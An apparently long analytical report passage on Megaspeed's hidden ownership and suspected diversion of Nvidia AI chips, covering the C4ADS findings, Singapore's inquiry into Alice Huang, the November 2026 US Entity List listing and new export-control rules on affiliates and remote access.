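The warning about undercounting does not apply to Megaspeed either. C4ADS probably missed many shipments like the 50 it found, but that is no reason to add any of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion to the total.

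### A "web" of owners who "may have ties"

C4ADS seems to have been less sure about Megaspeed's owners than about its other findings. In the summary, it used "almost certainly" for the undercount and "likely" for the three pathways, but only "may" for the owners' ties to China. Kondi probably had records that suggested a Chinese connection but none that proved who benefits from the company.

C4ADS refers to Megaspeed's "owners" in the plural, so it seems to believe that more than one person owns the company. Megaspeed has one registered shareholder, Swiftdata, and the press reports that Tan owns Swiftdata. If he owned all of it and held the shares for himself, he would be Megaspeed's only beneficial owner. If there are others, the public register is incomplete in an important way.

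This reading depends on the word "web", though, which C4ADS may have used loosely. Researchers who draw ownership charts often include former shareholders, relatives and sister companies, and Megaspeed had changed hands twice. If so, some of the people in the web may never have owned any of Megaspeed, or may have stopped owning it in 2023.

The word "ties" in the summary could cover very different kinds of ownership. Tan appears to live in Shanghai, so he would probably count as an owner with ties to China even if he had bought Megaspeed with his own money and acted for nobody else. The summary's statement would then be true, but it would give US officials no reason to think that the company's suppliers had needed licences. If instead one of the owners held shares for a company headquartered in Beijing, the suppliers may well have needed licences.

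The ties could also be old, like the "historical" Chinese state investment that Ganguly traced. C4ADS wrote about owners in the present tense. If it meant that literally, it was making a stronger claim, and would need to show that a particular person had an interest in Megaspeed after the November 2023 sale.

### How much the finding depends on earlier reporting

C4ADS took the $4.6 billion from the press, so *Covert Compute* is no extra confirmation of that figure.

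C4ADS also dated the imports from 2022, whereas Bloomberg counted from 2023, according to Thairath Online. The difference matters because throughout 2022 Megaspeed was still 7Road's Singapore subsidiary, under another name. Taken literally, C4ADS's dates would mean that 7Road, a Chinese games company, was already importing Nvidia hardware through Singapore before it sold the unit.

This is probably a mistake, since the first recorded shipments arrived in June 2024. C4ADS may have been thinking of the start of the US chip controls, which it also dated to 2022.

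The ownership finding also overlaps with earlier work. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Alice Huang and 7Road both had close ties to "a web of wealthy investors and tech companies" with data-centre projects in China. C4ADS supplied part of the analysis for that article, and its own report in September 2026 described a "web" of Megaspeed's owners.

If these are the same people, C4ADS had gone from describing the investors around Huang and 7Road to describing the owners of Megaspeed. Secret ownership is much harder to show than shared investments or board seats, which are common among wealthy investors in one city. Showing that one investor secretly owns part of another's company requires evidence about that company, such as a private agreement or a record of who receives the profits.

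Agreement between the two publications is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both could contain the same errors. People who compile corporate databases have to decide, for example, whether a "Huang Le" in a Singapore filing is the same person as a "Huang Le" in a Shanghai one. Many different Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. If a database wrongly merged two people, every analyst who used it would find the same false link. C4ADS cited WireScreen, one of the newspaper's sources, for several company relationships in its fact sheet, so it may well have used WireScreen for Megaspeed too.

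*Covert Compute* and the Times article should be treated as closer to one investigation than two. The finding could still be right. C4ADS knew the company before it wrote the report, and its careful wording counts in its favour.

### What was new

Suspicion about Megaspeed's owners was already public before September 2026. Senator Tom Cotton's office had published his complaint about "suspicious ownership" in October 2025, and Bloomberg had reported that December that the US government was investigating the company's ownership structure.

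C4ADS asked who Megaspeed's beneficial owners were, and suggested that there were several. Earlier, Nvidia had answered doubts about Megaspeed by pointing to its shareholders, and much of the press coverage had concerned the missing Mr Tan and his shell company.

An ownership analysis can also miss the main source of Chinese influence. Even a perfect ownership chart would not list a creditor and customer like Alibaba as a beneficial owner, unless its contracts gave it control. Culper published its evidence of Alibaba's deposits in May, four months before *Covert Compute* appeared, but C4ADS does not mention Alibaba in the summary.

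### What the headlines made of it

The technology press covered the report about a week later. In the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Ferreira (2026) said the chips were sold "to China". C4ADS had documented about $15 million of purchases and shipments. The only "billions" in its summary are Megaspeed's imports, which went to Southeast Asia.

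Billions of dollars' worth of chips probably have reached China. The Supermicro case alone would account for billions if the prosecutors are right, and Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling implies much more. The headline was wrong about what C4ADS had found, but it may be right about the trade as a whole.

A day later, Connor (2026), in *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network*, went further on the website TweakTown, with a full headline that ties the importer to a network "funneling" restricted chips into China. The New York Times had used the same verb in 2025, but it said that Megaspeed "funneled" chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Connor's story was probably based on Ferreira's, because the file name of its picture repeats Ferreira's headline almost word for word.

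C4ADS is partly to blame for the misunderstanding. It opened its summary by stating that restricted chips continue to reach China and that its analysis maps the "active pathways", including Megaspeed's ownership structure. The word "may" appears later, in the last of the three findings, so a journalist in a hurry could reasonably have concluded that C4ADS had caught Megaspeed sending chips to China.

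Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, handled the distinction better, writing in November that Megaspeed had rented advanced chips to Chinese companies and "may also have smuggled" some into China. He credited the $4.6 billion figure to Bloomberg. He considers the problem serious, and thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

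### What C4ADS recommended

C4ADS called for sustained coordination between BIS and its regional partners, "meaningful" checks on end users after a sale, and companies that treat compliance as a continuing duty. In its July fact sheet, C4ADS noted that BIS already requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but that gaps in enforcement remain. It called there for stronger and more consistent verification requirements for intermediaries between chip producers and final buyers.

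That last proposal fits Megaspeed well because the company got most of its chips through Aivres, not directly from Nvidia. A continuing duty would also fit, because Megaspeed's finances changed completely in the year after it became an Nvidia partner.

But these remedies mostly address diversion rather than hidden ownership. In the summary, C4ADS does not propose that chip buyers disclose their beneficial owners, or that suppliers refuse to sell until they do, although either measure would follow more directly from what it wrote about Megaspeed.

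## November and December 2026: Singapore's findings and the US blacklisting

On 12 November 2026, two months after C4ADS suggested that Megaspeed had several hidden owners, the Singapore government said Alice Huang had been "one of the key controllers" of the company. The company's public register had not listed her as a director since November 2023. On 23 November 2026, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed because it saw a risk that the company would divert chips, but it did not say who owns the company.

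### Singapore's police inquiry

Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police and customs opened the case without a request from any other government. They suspected several companies and their key officers of making false declarations about server purchases.

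Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to a supplier. A Singapore company may commit fraud under Singapore law if it tells a server maker that it will use the machines in Malaysia while planning to resell them in China. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud of this kind, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

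The servers in this inquiry went through Singapore to Malaysia. To find out whether they then went somewhere else, contrary to the declarations, the police needed records from the countries the servers came from and the countries where they ended up.

The ministry complained that it had not received enough help. Supermicro, the American server maker, gave the police only limited cooperation. Singapore asked US officials to intervene in July 2025 and several more times from that September, with little result. US prosecutors may have been reluctant to share evidence because they have accused Supermicro employees of diverting chips in a separate case.

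It is unclear how many of Megaspeed's own servers the inquiry covers. By Culper's count, Aivres supplied all but about $600 million of the hardware, so Supermicro could have directly supplied only a small part. The Aivres servers shipped in June 2024 flew from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and may never have passed through Singapore. The police may therefore be examining a small share of the $4.6 billion, or mostly servers that other companies bought.

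### Why Singapore let Alice Huang go

BIS officers inspected Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 with Alice Huang present. The ministry called this a voluntary check, while the Department of Justice later called it an "enforcement action". Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day for their own inquiry. They also took her passport to ensure she would be available, because she was not based in Singapore.

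The ministry said Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from that visit. This conflicts with The New York Times' sources, who said US officials had told Singapore about their concerns after the Sedenak visit in September 2024. The Americans may have spoken to a different agency or not named the company. The ministry's account is on the record and the newspaper's sources are anonymous, but Singapore has an interest in showing that it acted on its own initiative.

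In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence to establish that Huang had committed any offence relating to the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information "to downplay her role in Megaspeed". They gave her a stern warning and barred her from re-entering Singapore. On 26 February, they returned her passport, which they had taken eight months earlier, and she left the same day.

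Neither conclusion came from a court. The finding in Huang's favour concerns only declarations that may have broken Singapore law, and the police reached it without much of the information they had requested. It does not establish that the servers stayed in Malaysia or that Megaspeed complied with American rules.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. The ministry did not name the six, who may or may not include Tan Yong Pong, the registered director. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

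### A controller who was not on the register

The ministry's statement is the best public evidence so far about who controlled Megaspeed. It described Huang as the company's chief executive and chairperson at the time, and as one of its key controllers. The register listed Tan as the sole director and Swiftdata as the sole shareholder.

A chief executive does not have to be a director, so that title is consistent with the register. The other two are harder to reconcile with it. A chairperson normally leads the board, but Huang was not on Megaspeed's registered board. And if she was a key controller in 2025, control had not passed entirely to Tan when Huang Le Limited transferred its shares in November 2023.

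The ministry did not explain how she controlled the company. Someone may have held shares for her under a private agreement, which would make her a beneficial owner, or the staff may have taken her orders, which would not. She could also have had a right to a share of the profits without voting rights.

"One of" means there was at least one other controller. That fits C4ADS's reference to several beneficial owners, but the ministry and C4ADS may have been describing different people. The other controller could be Tan or an investor who has never appeared in the company's filings.

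Huang's inaccurate answers are some evidence that her role was larger than Megaspeed's filings suggested. BIS interviewed her as chief executive on the day the police first questioned her, so she could hardly have hidden that title. She may have understated her authority or her financial interest. But she had a reason to do so even if she owned none of the company, because the police were trying to establish who was responsible for its declarations.

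The ministry described Huang as a Hong Kong resident, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for the headquarters test. If she ran Megaspeed from Hong Kong or Shanghai, US prosecutors could argue that the company was really headquartered in China and that its suppliers needed licences, regardless of who owned its shares.

Megaspeed could answer that it had an office, a director and a registered address in Singapore, and that BIS had not defined "headquartered" when it introduced the test. The ministry did not say where Huang worked. Prosecutors might still find this argument easier to prove than ownership by a hidden Chinese parent, because emails and travel records could show where she made decisions even if nobody found a nominee agreement.

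Her authority matters especially for Speedmatrix's $804 million order from Aivres in July 2025, the month after BIS inspected Megaspeed and Singapore's police took its chief executive's passport. Most companies would hesitate to spend that much in those circumstances. Knowing who approved the order would be better evidence of control than anything in the register.

### Megaspeed's account

Megaspeed issued Tan's statement about its American law firm's review on the day Singapore published its findings. Three days later, the company told the Associated Press that Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and had no current role, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Megaspeed also said that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation, and it denied breaking any law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*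 (2026), the company also said the claims in press reports lacked verifiable evidence.

By giving that date, Megaspeed confirmed that Huang had stayed on long after she left its board. The Straits Times asked what position she had held before leaving, but Megaspeed did not respond. Tan now signs as chairman and chief executive, the two posts that Singapore says Huang held in June 2025.

She may really have left. She was under investigation in Singapore and could not travel, which would be a good reason for her to resign or for the company to remove her. But she had already given up her formal position in 2023 without giving up control, so Megaspeed's statement that she now has no role is not enough to establish that she left. The only public evidence against that statement is the account of an unnamed employee, who told Culper that she was still the boss.

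The law firm's inventory could do more to establish what happened to the chips, provided its lawyers work from the suppliers' serial numbers. If Megaspeed sold some servers, the lawyers can ask for the contract and the buyer's address. But Megaspeed is the firm's client and can normally decide whether to publish the results. It has not published a count. Tan did not announce a review of who owns Megaspeed, although a lawyer checking whether its suppliers needed licences would have to ask about ownership.

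### The Entity List decision

The US government added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The fullest account of the official notice is *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. BIS filed the notice at 4:15 p.m. in Washington. It took effect that day and was due to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 November.

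| Company | Country in the notice | Known role | Details in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | The cloud company | Also known as 7Road International |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's registered owner | Addresses in Sin Ming Lane and Venture Drive |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that paid Megaspeed in advance | Address in Bras Basah Road |
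| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Subsidiary that imported most of the chips | Three addresses, in Johor and Selangor |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Probably the Indonesian subsidiary | The same three addresses as Speedmatrix |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Subsidiary | Four addresses, one of them next door to Speedmatrix |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Subsidiary | Also known as 7Road International |

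BIS gave the same reason for all seven, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing equipment to unauthorised uses or users. It did not say that any of them had diverted equipment, and it named no chips, transactions or recipients.

That is enough for a listing under US rules, which require reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The listing therefore shows that most of the departments thought the risk was serious, but BIS did not publish the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge it.

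Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications. The requirement applies to software and spare parts as well as chips, and to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It also applies to shipments from third countries and transfers within one country. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) described the decision more narrowly, as barring Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors.

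BIS let suppliers complete deliveries on the old terms until 23 December if the goods were already on their way to a port or destination on 23 November under a real order.

The listing probably affects new purchases mainly by restricting Aivres, which had taken orders despite Nvidia's own "no sell" list, because the Entity List binds every supplier. It does not confiscate chips that Megaspeed already has, freeze its money or cancel its contracts with Alibaba. But Megaspeed may struggle over time to keep its existing servers working because, according to Liang, listed companies can find American spare parts harder to get.

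### Why then?

Commerce agents interviewed Huang 17 months before the department listed Megaspeed. 吳 (2026) writes in a Taiwanese article, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, that the Financial Times and others had reported that Commerce was delaying the decision. A week before the listing, Commerce and Justice said in a joint statement that they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting about the case, but they did not identify the reports.

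Commerce may have waited because adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have alerted people whom criminal investigators were still watching. That explanation is weaker for the later months, because Huang had known about the inquiry since her interview and The New York Times had described it in October 2025. Political attention may have sped up the decision. BIS had not added anyone to the list earlier in 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the only two rules BIS had previously issued on the list that year removed a Turkish company and two addresses of a Hong Kong company.

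The departments also defended their record in their joint statement, saying that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. No charges against Megaspeed are public.

### What the notice shows about ownership

BIS did not describe any shareholdings in the notice. Its choice of companies gives a few clues to how it saw the group.

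BIS listed Swiftdata, Megaspeed's registered owner, which made it harder for Swiftdata to take over Megaspeed's purchases. But BIS did not list Tan or Alice Huang, or say whether Swiftdata held the shares for anyone else. One of the Swiftdata addresses in the notice is in Sin Ming Lane, the same street as the business complex where The Straits Times found an interior design firm. BIS may have copied that address from the company register, so the notice may rely partly on filings that reporters had already read.

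Megaspeed was called "7Road International" until March 2023, so the name's appearance in the notice is not evidence that 7Road still owns the company. BIS did not list 7Road, the Chinese games company. Oddly, BIS gave the Thai subsidiary the same former name, including the suffix "Pte. Ltd.", which Singapore companies use. Either the Thai company traded under that name or somebody copied it from the Singapore entry.

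The addresses of three subsidiaries suggest that one group of managers ran them as a single business, but do not show who those managers worked for. Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International have the same three Malaysian addresses, including unit B0342 at Eko Galleria, a shopping centre in Johor. MSFusion uses unit B0341 there.

Apex is a different case because it belongs to Alibaba, not Megaspeed. BIS did not name Alibaba in the notice or explain why it listed Apex alongside Megaspeed. Apex had financed the hardware and arranged to use it, so BIS may have seen Apex as the likely unauthorised user. BIS may also have wanted to stop Apex from buying the servers itself once Megaspeed no longer could. Neither explanation requires Alibaba to own any part of Megaspeed.

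The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed only four Megaspeed subsidiaries, while the company reported seven in its 2024 accounts. The Affiliates Rule would probably cover the others, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the listing in Canberra on 24 November. He said Singapore's inquiry and its discussions with American officials were continuing, and that he did not want companies to treat Singapore as a "conduit" around American export controls, according to CNBC's account in Bot Mutiny. He added nothing to the ministry's findings on who controlled Megaspeed.

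Malaysia's trade ministry disputed part of the American list. According to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026), which relays a report in Nation Thailand, the ministry recognised only MSFusion and Speedmatrix as Malaysian companies and had no record of PT Megaspeed International operating or renting space in a Malaysian data centre. This account warrants some caution because the Taiwanese outlet could not find the ministry's original statement.

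If Malaysia is right, BIS probably listed PT Megaspeed, an Indonesian company, under the wrong country. The mistake would not suggest that the case against Megaspeed is wrong. But Megaspeed imported some of its chips into Indonesia, and because the notice gives no Indonesian address for PT Megaspeed, a supplier there that searched the list by address could miss it.

The Malaysian ministry had already tried to distance itself from the company on 13 November, when it said it had never approved Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits to check equipment were routine. Speedmatrix had brought its own servers into data centres where it was a tenant. Malaysia does not require a permit to import the chips, so the ministry could have known very little about the buyer when the chips arrived.

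Since July 2025, anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit from the ministry. If Megaspeed has since moved chips from there to China without a permit, it has broken Malaysian law as well as American law. The ministry said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country and, if so, whether the exports were lawful. It has not published the results.

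### The Shanghai data centre

Bloomberg has reported the most specific evidence that might connect Alice Huang with restricted chips inside China. It concerns a Shanghai data centre with ties to her, and includes the 2024 investor presentation in which Megaspeed advertised a large cluster of Nvidia chips in an unnamed area, and a 96 million yuan loan (roughly $14 million) secured on a rack of Blackwell chips. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

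The date of the presentation could help explain it. If Megaspeed was advertising a large working cluster before its first recorded shipments in late June 2024, it was either referring to somebody else's chips or exaggerating to attract investors. If the presentation came later in the year, "a specific area" could have meant Johor.

The loan is more interesting, because Blackwell racks need a US licence to enter China, and a lender that takes equipment as security usually has reason to check that it exists. The amount is puzzling because Speedmatrix paid less than $4 million for a complete GB300 rack, including additional components, and the loan was at least three and a half times that. Either the borrower offered other security too, or the lender valued the rack far above its price in Malaysia.

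Even if a rack was in Shanghai, it may not have come from Megaspeed. Smugglers had other sources, and Huang's connections with data-centre investors in China predated Megaspeed's chip purchases. The best evidence would be a serial number from the rack that matched a shipment to Speedmatrix, which would prove that Megaspeed's hardware had reached China. But a rack of 72 chips would be less than 0.2% of the Blackwells that Nvidia's staff apparently had not seen.

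### The intelligence allegation

Press reports in November also said that US intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nobody has published evidence that would let outsiders test this. The Justice Department had not determined whether she was a Chinese agent, according to 黃, and Beijing denies it. Singapore's government said it had not investigated her for espionage, so its decision to let her leave is not evidence either way.

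The allegation is weak evidence of who owns Megaspeed. Even if it is true, Huang could have run the company for private investors, and the ultimate parent could still be Singaporean. She could also have held Megaspeed for a Chinese company without the allegation being true. The allegation would bear on ownership only if someone showed that a Chinese agency had supplied the money or directed her decisions at Megaspeed.

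### Nvidia's vetting and Jensen Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after admitting to affairs, including the one with Alice Huang. The board reinstated him on 23 November, hours before the blacklisting, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The relationship matters because Nvidia's compliance team had to vet a customer whose chief executive was close to Nvidia's own. Employees might have hesitated to ask difficult questions about her, even if he never told them to approve anything. No public evidence shows that he intervened in the vetting.

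Jensen Huang also had a chance to learn things about Megaspeed that were not in its filings. If he knew that Alice Huang was running the company and where she was running it from, he had information relevant to the headquarters test. It is not public whether he knew those details or passed any of them to the people vetting Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny reports that a shareholder has sued him and other Nvidia officers and directors, citing Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed. That case might eventually bring the vetting records into court.

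On 3 December, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. He had played down the risk of smuggling at Computex in May 2025. In his testimony, he also disputed that Alice Huang was a Chinese asset and apologised for falling short of Nvidia's standards.

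Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Both statements could be true even if Megaspeed diverted chips or hid its owner, because a supplier can follow the rules and still be deceived. The official did not clear Megaspeed, which remains under criminal investigation. Lawmakers indicated they would continue their own inquiry.

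## Enforcement: what US and Singaporean rules can do about hidden owners

When Megaspeed bought its first billion dollars' worth of hardware in 2024, the ownership rules required a supplier to get a licence only if the supplier knew that the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. US and Malaysian officials have since added four measures, three of which would have done little about a hidden owner. The fourth, a US rule of November 2026 on remote access, covers most of what Megaspeed did for Alibaba because it depends on who uses the chips rather than who owns the buyer.

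### Warning signs for exporters

On 13 May 2025, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a list of warning signs and recommended checks. BIS advised suppliers to check when a new customer was incorporated, whether it had a parent headquartered in China or Macau, and whether its data centre had the power and cooling to run the chips. One warning sign was a customer that had received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.

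Guidance is not law, but a supplier that ignores its warning signs risks a finding that it knew about a violation, even if it later claims it didn't. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. For an order the size of Speedmatrix's $804 million purchase from Aivres, the maximum would be about $1.6 billion.

That order, placed two months after BIS issued the guidance, is the best test of what a supplier following the guidance could have caught. Megaspeed would probably have passed the ownership check, because a supplier that looked for a parent company would have found Swiftdata, in Singapore. It would have done worse on the other checks, because it had no history with advanced chips before 2022 and Speedmatrix's shipping address was a run-down shopfront. An older BIS list of warning signs also includes customers with little or no business background, and Megaspeed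 had almost no revenue when it became an Nvidia partner.

These signs are reasons to ask who is paying, though they don't identify an owner. In Megaspeed's case, an honest answer would have led to Alibaba. But the guidance came after Megaspeed had bought much of its hardware, and it left each supplier to decide when it had asked enough questions.

### Malaysia's export permit

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits under its Strategic Trade Act to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

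The permit requirement could help investigators even though smugglers would not apply for a permit. If the lawyers' inventory shows that servers are missing from Malaysia, and the trade ministry has no permit for them, investigators would have evidence of a Malaysian offence without having to prove who received the servers in China.

The permit requirement does not cover ownership, so a company secretly owned by a Chinese firm could keep every chip in Johor without needing a permit.

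### The Affiliates Rule and the 50% calculation

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions applied to the companies named on the list but not automatically to their separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a blacklisted firm could set up a new company and buy through it. The Affiliates Rule closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

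BIS modelled the count on the US Treasury's long-standing 50% rule for financial sanctions. The supplier starts at the top of the ownership chain and works down one company at a time. If listed parties together own at least half of a company, the supplier treats it as restricted and counts all of its shares in the next company down. If they own less than half, the supplier counts none of those shares.

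Suppose BIS has put Lantern Cloud, the invented Beijing company from the earlier example, on the Entity List. Grey Heron is the offshore company, and Kiln Compute is the Malaysian company that wants the chips. Independent investors own all the other shares.

| Structure | Lantern's indirect share of Kiln | Does the rule cover Kiln? |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern owns 60% of Grey Heron, which owns 50% of Kiln | 60% × 50% = 30% | Yes. Grey Heron is over the threshold, so its 50% of Kiln counts in full |
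| Lantern owns 49% of Grey Heron, which owns 100% of Kiln | 49% × 100% = 49% | No. Grey Heron is under the threshold, so none of its shares count |
| Lantern owns no shares but lends Kiln the full price of its chips | 0% | No |

The rule therefore covers Kiln when Lantern is entitled to 30% of Kiln's profits but not when it is entitled to 49%. This makes some sense because Lantern can decide how Grey Heron votes if it owns 60% of Grey Heron, whereas other shareholders can outvote it if it owns 49%. But if the other 51% belongs to many small investors who rarely vote, Lantern would probably control Grey Heron anyway.

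The threshold is also easy to avoid. In the first structure, Lantern could get just below it by selling 11% of Grey Heron to a friendly investor. The sale would not help if the investor were also on the Entity List, because BIS adds the stakes of listed parties together.

The third structure most resembles what is publicly known about Alibaba and Megaspeed. BIS said that control without ownership does not bring a company under the rule, though significant ties to a listed party are a warning sign. A supplier that knows a listed party owns some of its customer must find out how much, and if it can't, it must get a licence or drop the sale. This duty is strong, but it begins only once the supplier knows there is a listed owner. If Ms Tan holds Lantern's shares under a private agreement, the supplier may never find out.

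Even if fully in force, the Affiliates Rule would not have restricted Megaspeed's purchases. None of the company's known owners was on the Entity List until November 2026. Aivres had a listed parent, Inspur, but it bought its Nvidia chips inside the United States, where a sale is not an export.

The rule was also in force for only about six weeks, from the end of September 2025 until 10 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year. The bureau has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 and plans to consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking.

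The suspension stems from trade negotiations and has little to do with chips or hidden owners. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents its extension as part of the US-China trade truce. China made a matching concession. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November and credited the latest round of trade talks. Both suspensions run out at about the same time. Whether the Affiliates Rule returns probably depends more on those talks than on how well it works.

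### Does listing Megaspeed restrict its subsidiaries?

The listing restricts Speedmatrix and the other subsidiaries that BIS named. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically restrict the company's remaining subsidiaries. The company's 2024 accounts included three of these.

A supplier still couldn't use one of those three to get around the list. If an unlisted affiliate in Australia ordered servers for Speedmatrix, the supplier would need a licence because Speedmatrix would be the end user. If the affiliate wanted the servers for itself, the supplier could sell to it, subject to any other controls, but would have an obvious reason to ask questions first.

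If BIS lets the suspension lapse in January, the rule will cover any foreign subsidiary that Megaspeed owns at least half of, but it will not cover a listed company's owners. Listing Megaspeed and Swiftdata does not restrict Tan Yong Pong, who reportedly owns them, and listing Apex does not restrict its parent, Alibaba. If Tan set up another company in his own name, the rule would not cover it, because no listed party would own any of it. Nor would the rule cover Novagate, the cloud company that Culper believes is an undeclared offshoot, unless Megaspeed or another listed party owns at least half of it.

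The best defence against a replacement company is to put the people behind it on the Entity List. BIS can list individuals, but it did not list Tan or Alice Huang. If Megaspeed has other beneficial owners, as C4ADS suggested, BIS would have to identify them before listing them.

An Entity List decision doesn't directly stop a landlord from renting space to a listed company. However, Malaysian officials are advising data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide services to them, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). If the data centres comply, Megaspeed may have nowhere to run its existing servers. That would hurt it more than losing access to new ones, since its customers have already paid for much of the existing hardware. It would also give Megaspeed a reason to move or sell the servers while investigators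 want to count them.

### The remote-access rule

For years, US export controls did not cover renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing it over a network was outside the export rules and said so again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, four days before Megaspeed's listing. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

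The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still controls the chips, not the rental of computing power itself. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) says a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This includes indirect access. BIS will decide applications case by case.

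Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses to score single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $23 million at the prices in Megaspeed's records. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 racks in July 2025, and about three of them would reach the threshold.

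Megaspeed would have crossed this line almost immediately. In June 2024, Aivres flew perhaps 800 H800 chips, which have the same score as H100s, to Kuala Lumpur. If all of them were for Alibaba, that shipment alone would have needed a licence. A provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

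Under this test, a prosecutor would not need to know who owns Megaspeed. Apex is a Singapore company, but its ultimate parent is Alibaba, which is publicly known to have its headquarters in China. Identifying a customer that has paid billions of dollars is much easier than proving a private agreement between a shareholder and someone in Shanghai.

But a Chinese company now has more reason to hide that it is the customer. Lantern could rent chips through a Singapore company with its own Ms Tan. The words "direct or indirect" cover that arrangement, but the supplier still has to know about it. BIS has tried to address this by requiring chip exporters and data centres to check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China and other arms-embargoed countries. This check is broader than the headquarters test because it covers individuals and control without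 shares. A supplier would have to look for Mr Li, the invented private investor in Shanghai, as well as for Lantern, but finding him would not by itself trigger the headquarters test.

The other main change makes that gap less important for new sales. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever owns the buyer, and BIS can ask about the buyer's owners and money before deciding. BIS exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the sales.

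*Chips already in Malaysia.* The rule is more lenient on existing servers. A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a weak threat to Megaspeed, which BIS has since blacklisted. It is much more serious for a landlord such as YTL, which will presumably want more American hardware. YTL owns the Johor data centre where Speedmatrix reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. When an existing site starts such a service, BIS places the duty on the data centre's owner or operator, among others, so it may be able to put pressure on Megaspeed through the landlord.

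Alibaba may also try to use an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products to shoppers. It runs some of the world's largest shopping sites, so it has plenty of such work. An outsider can't easily tell from the power consumption of a rack in Johor whether the chips are running a recommender system or training a language model, and would need access to the customer's logs to find out.

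The rule applies to future conduct, so prosecutors will mostly have to judge Megaspeed's earlier purchases by the rules in force at the time. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of older data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

### What Singapore and the British Virgin Islands require

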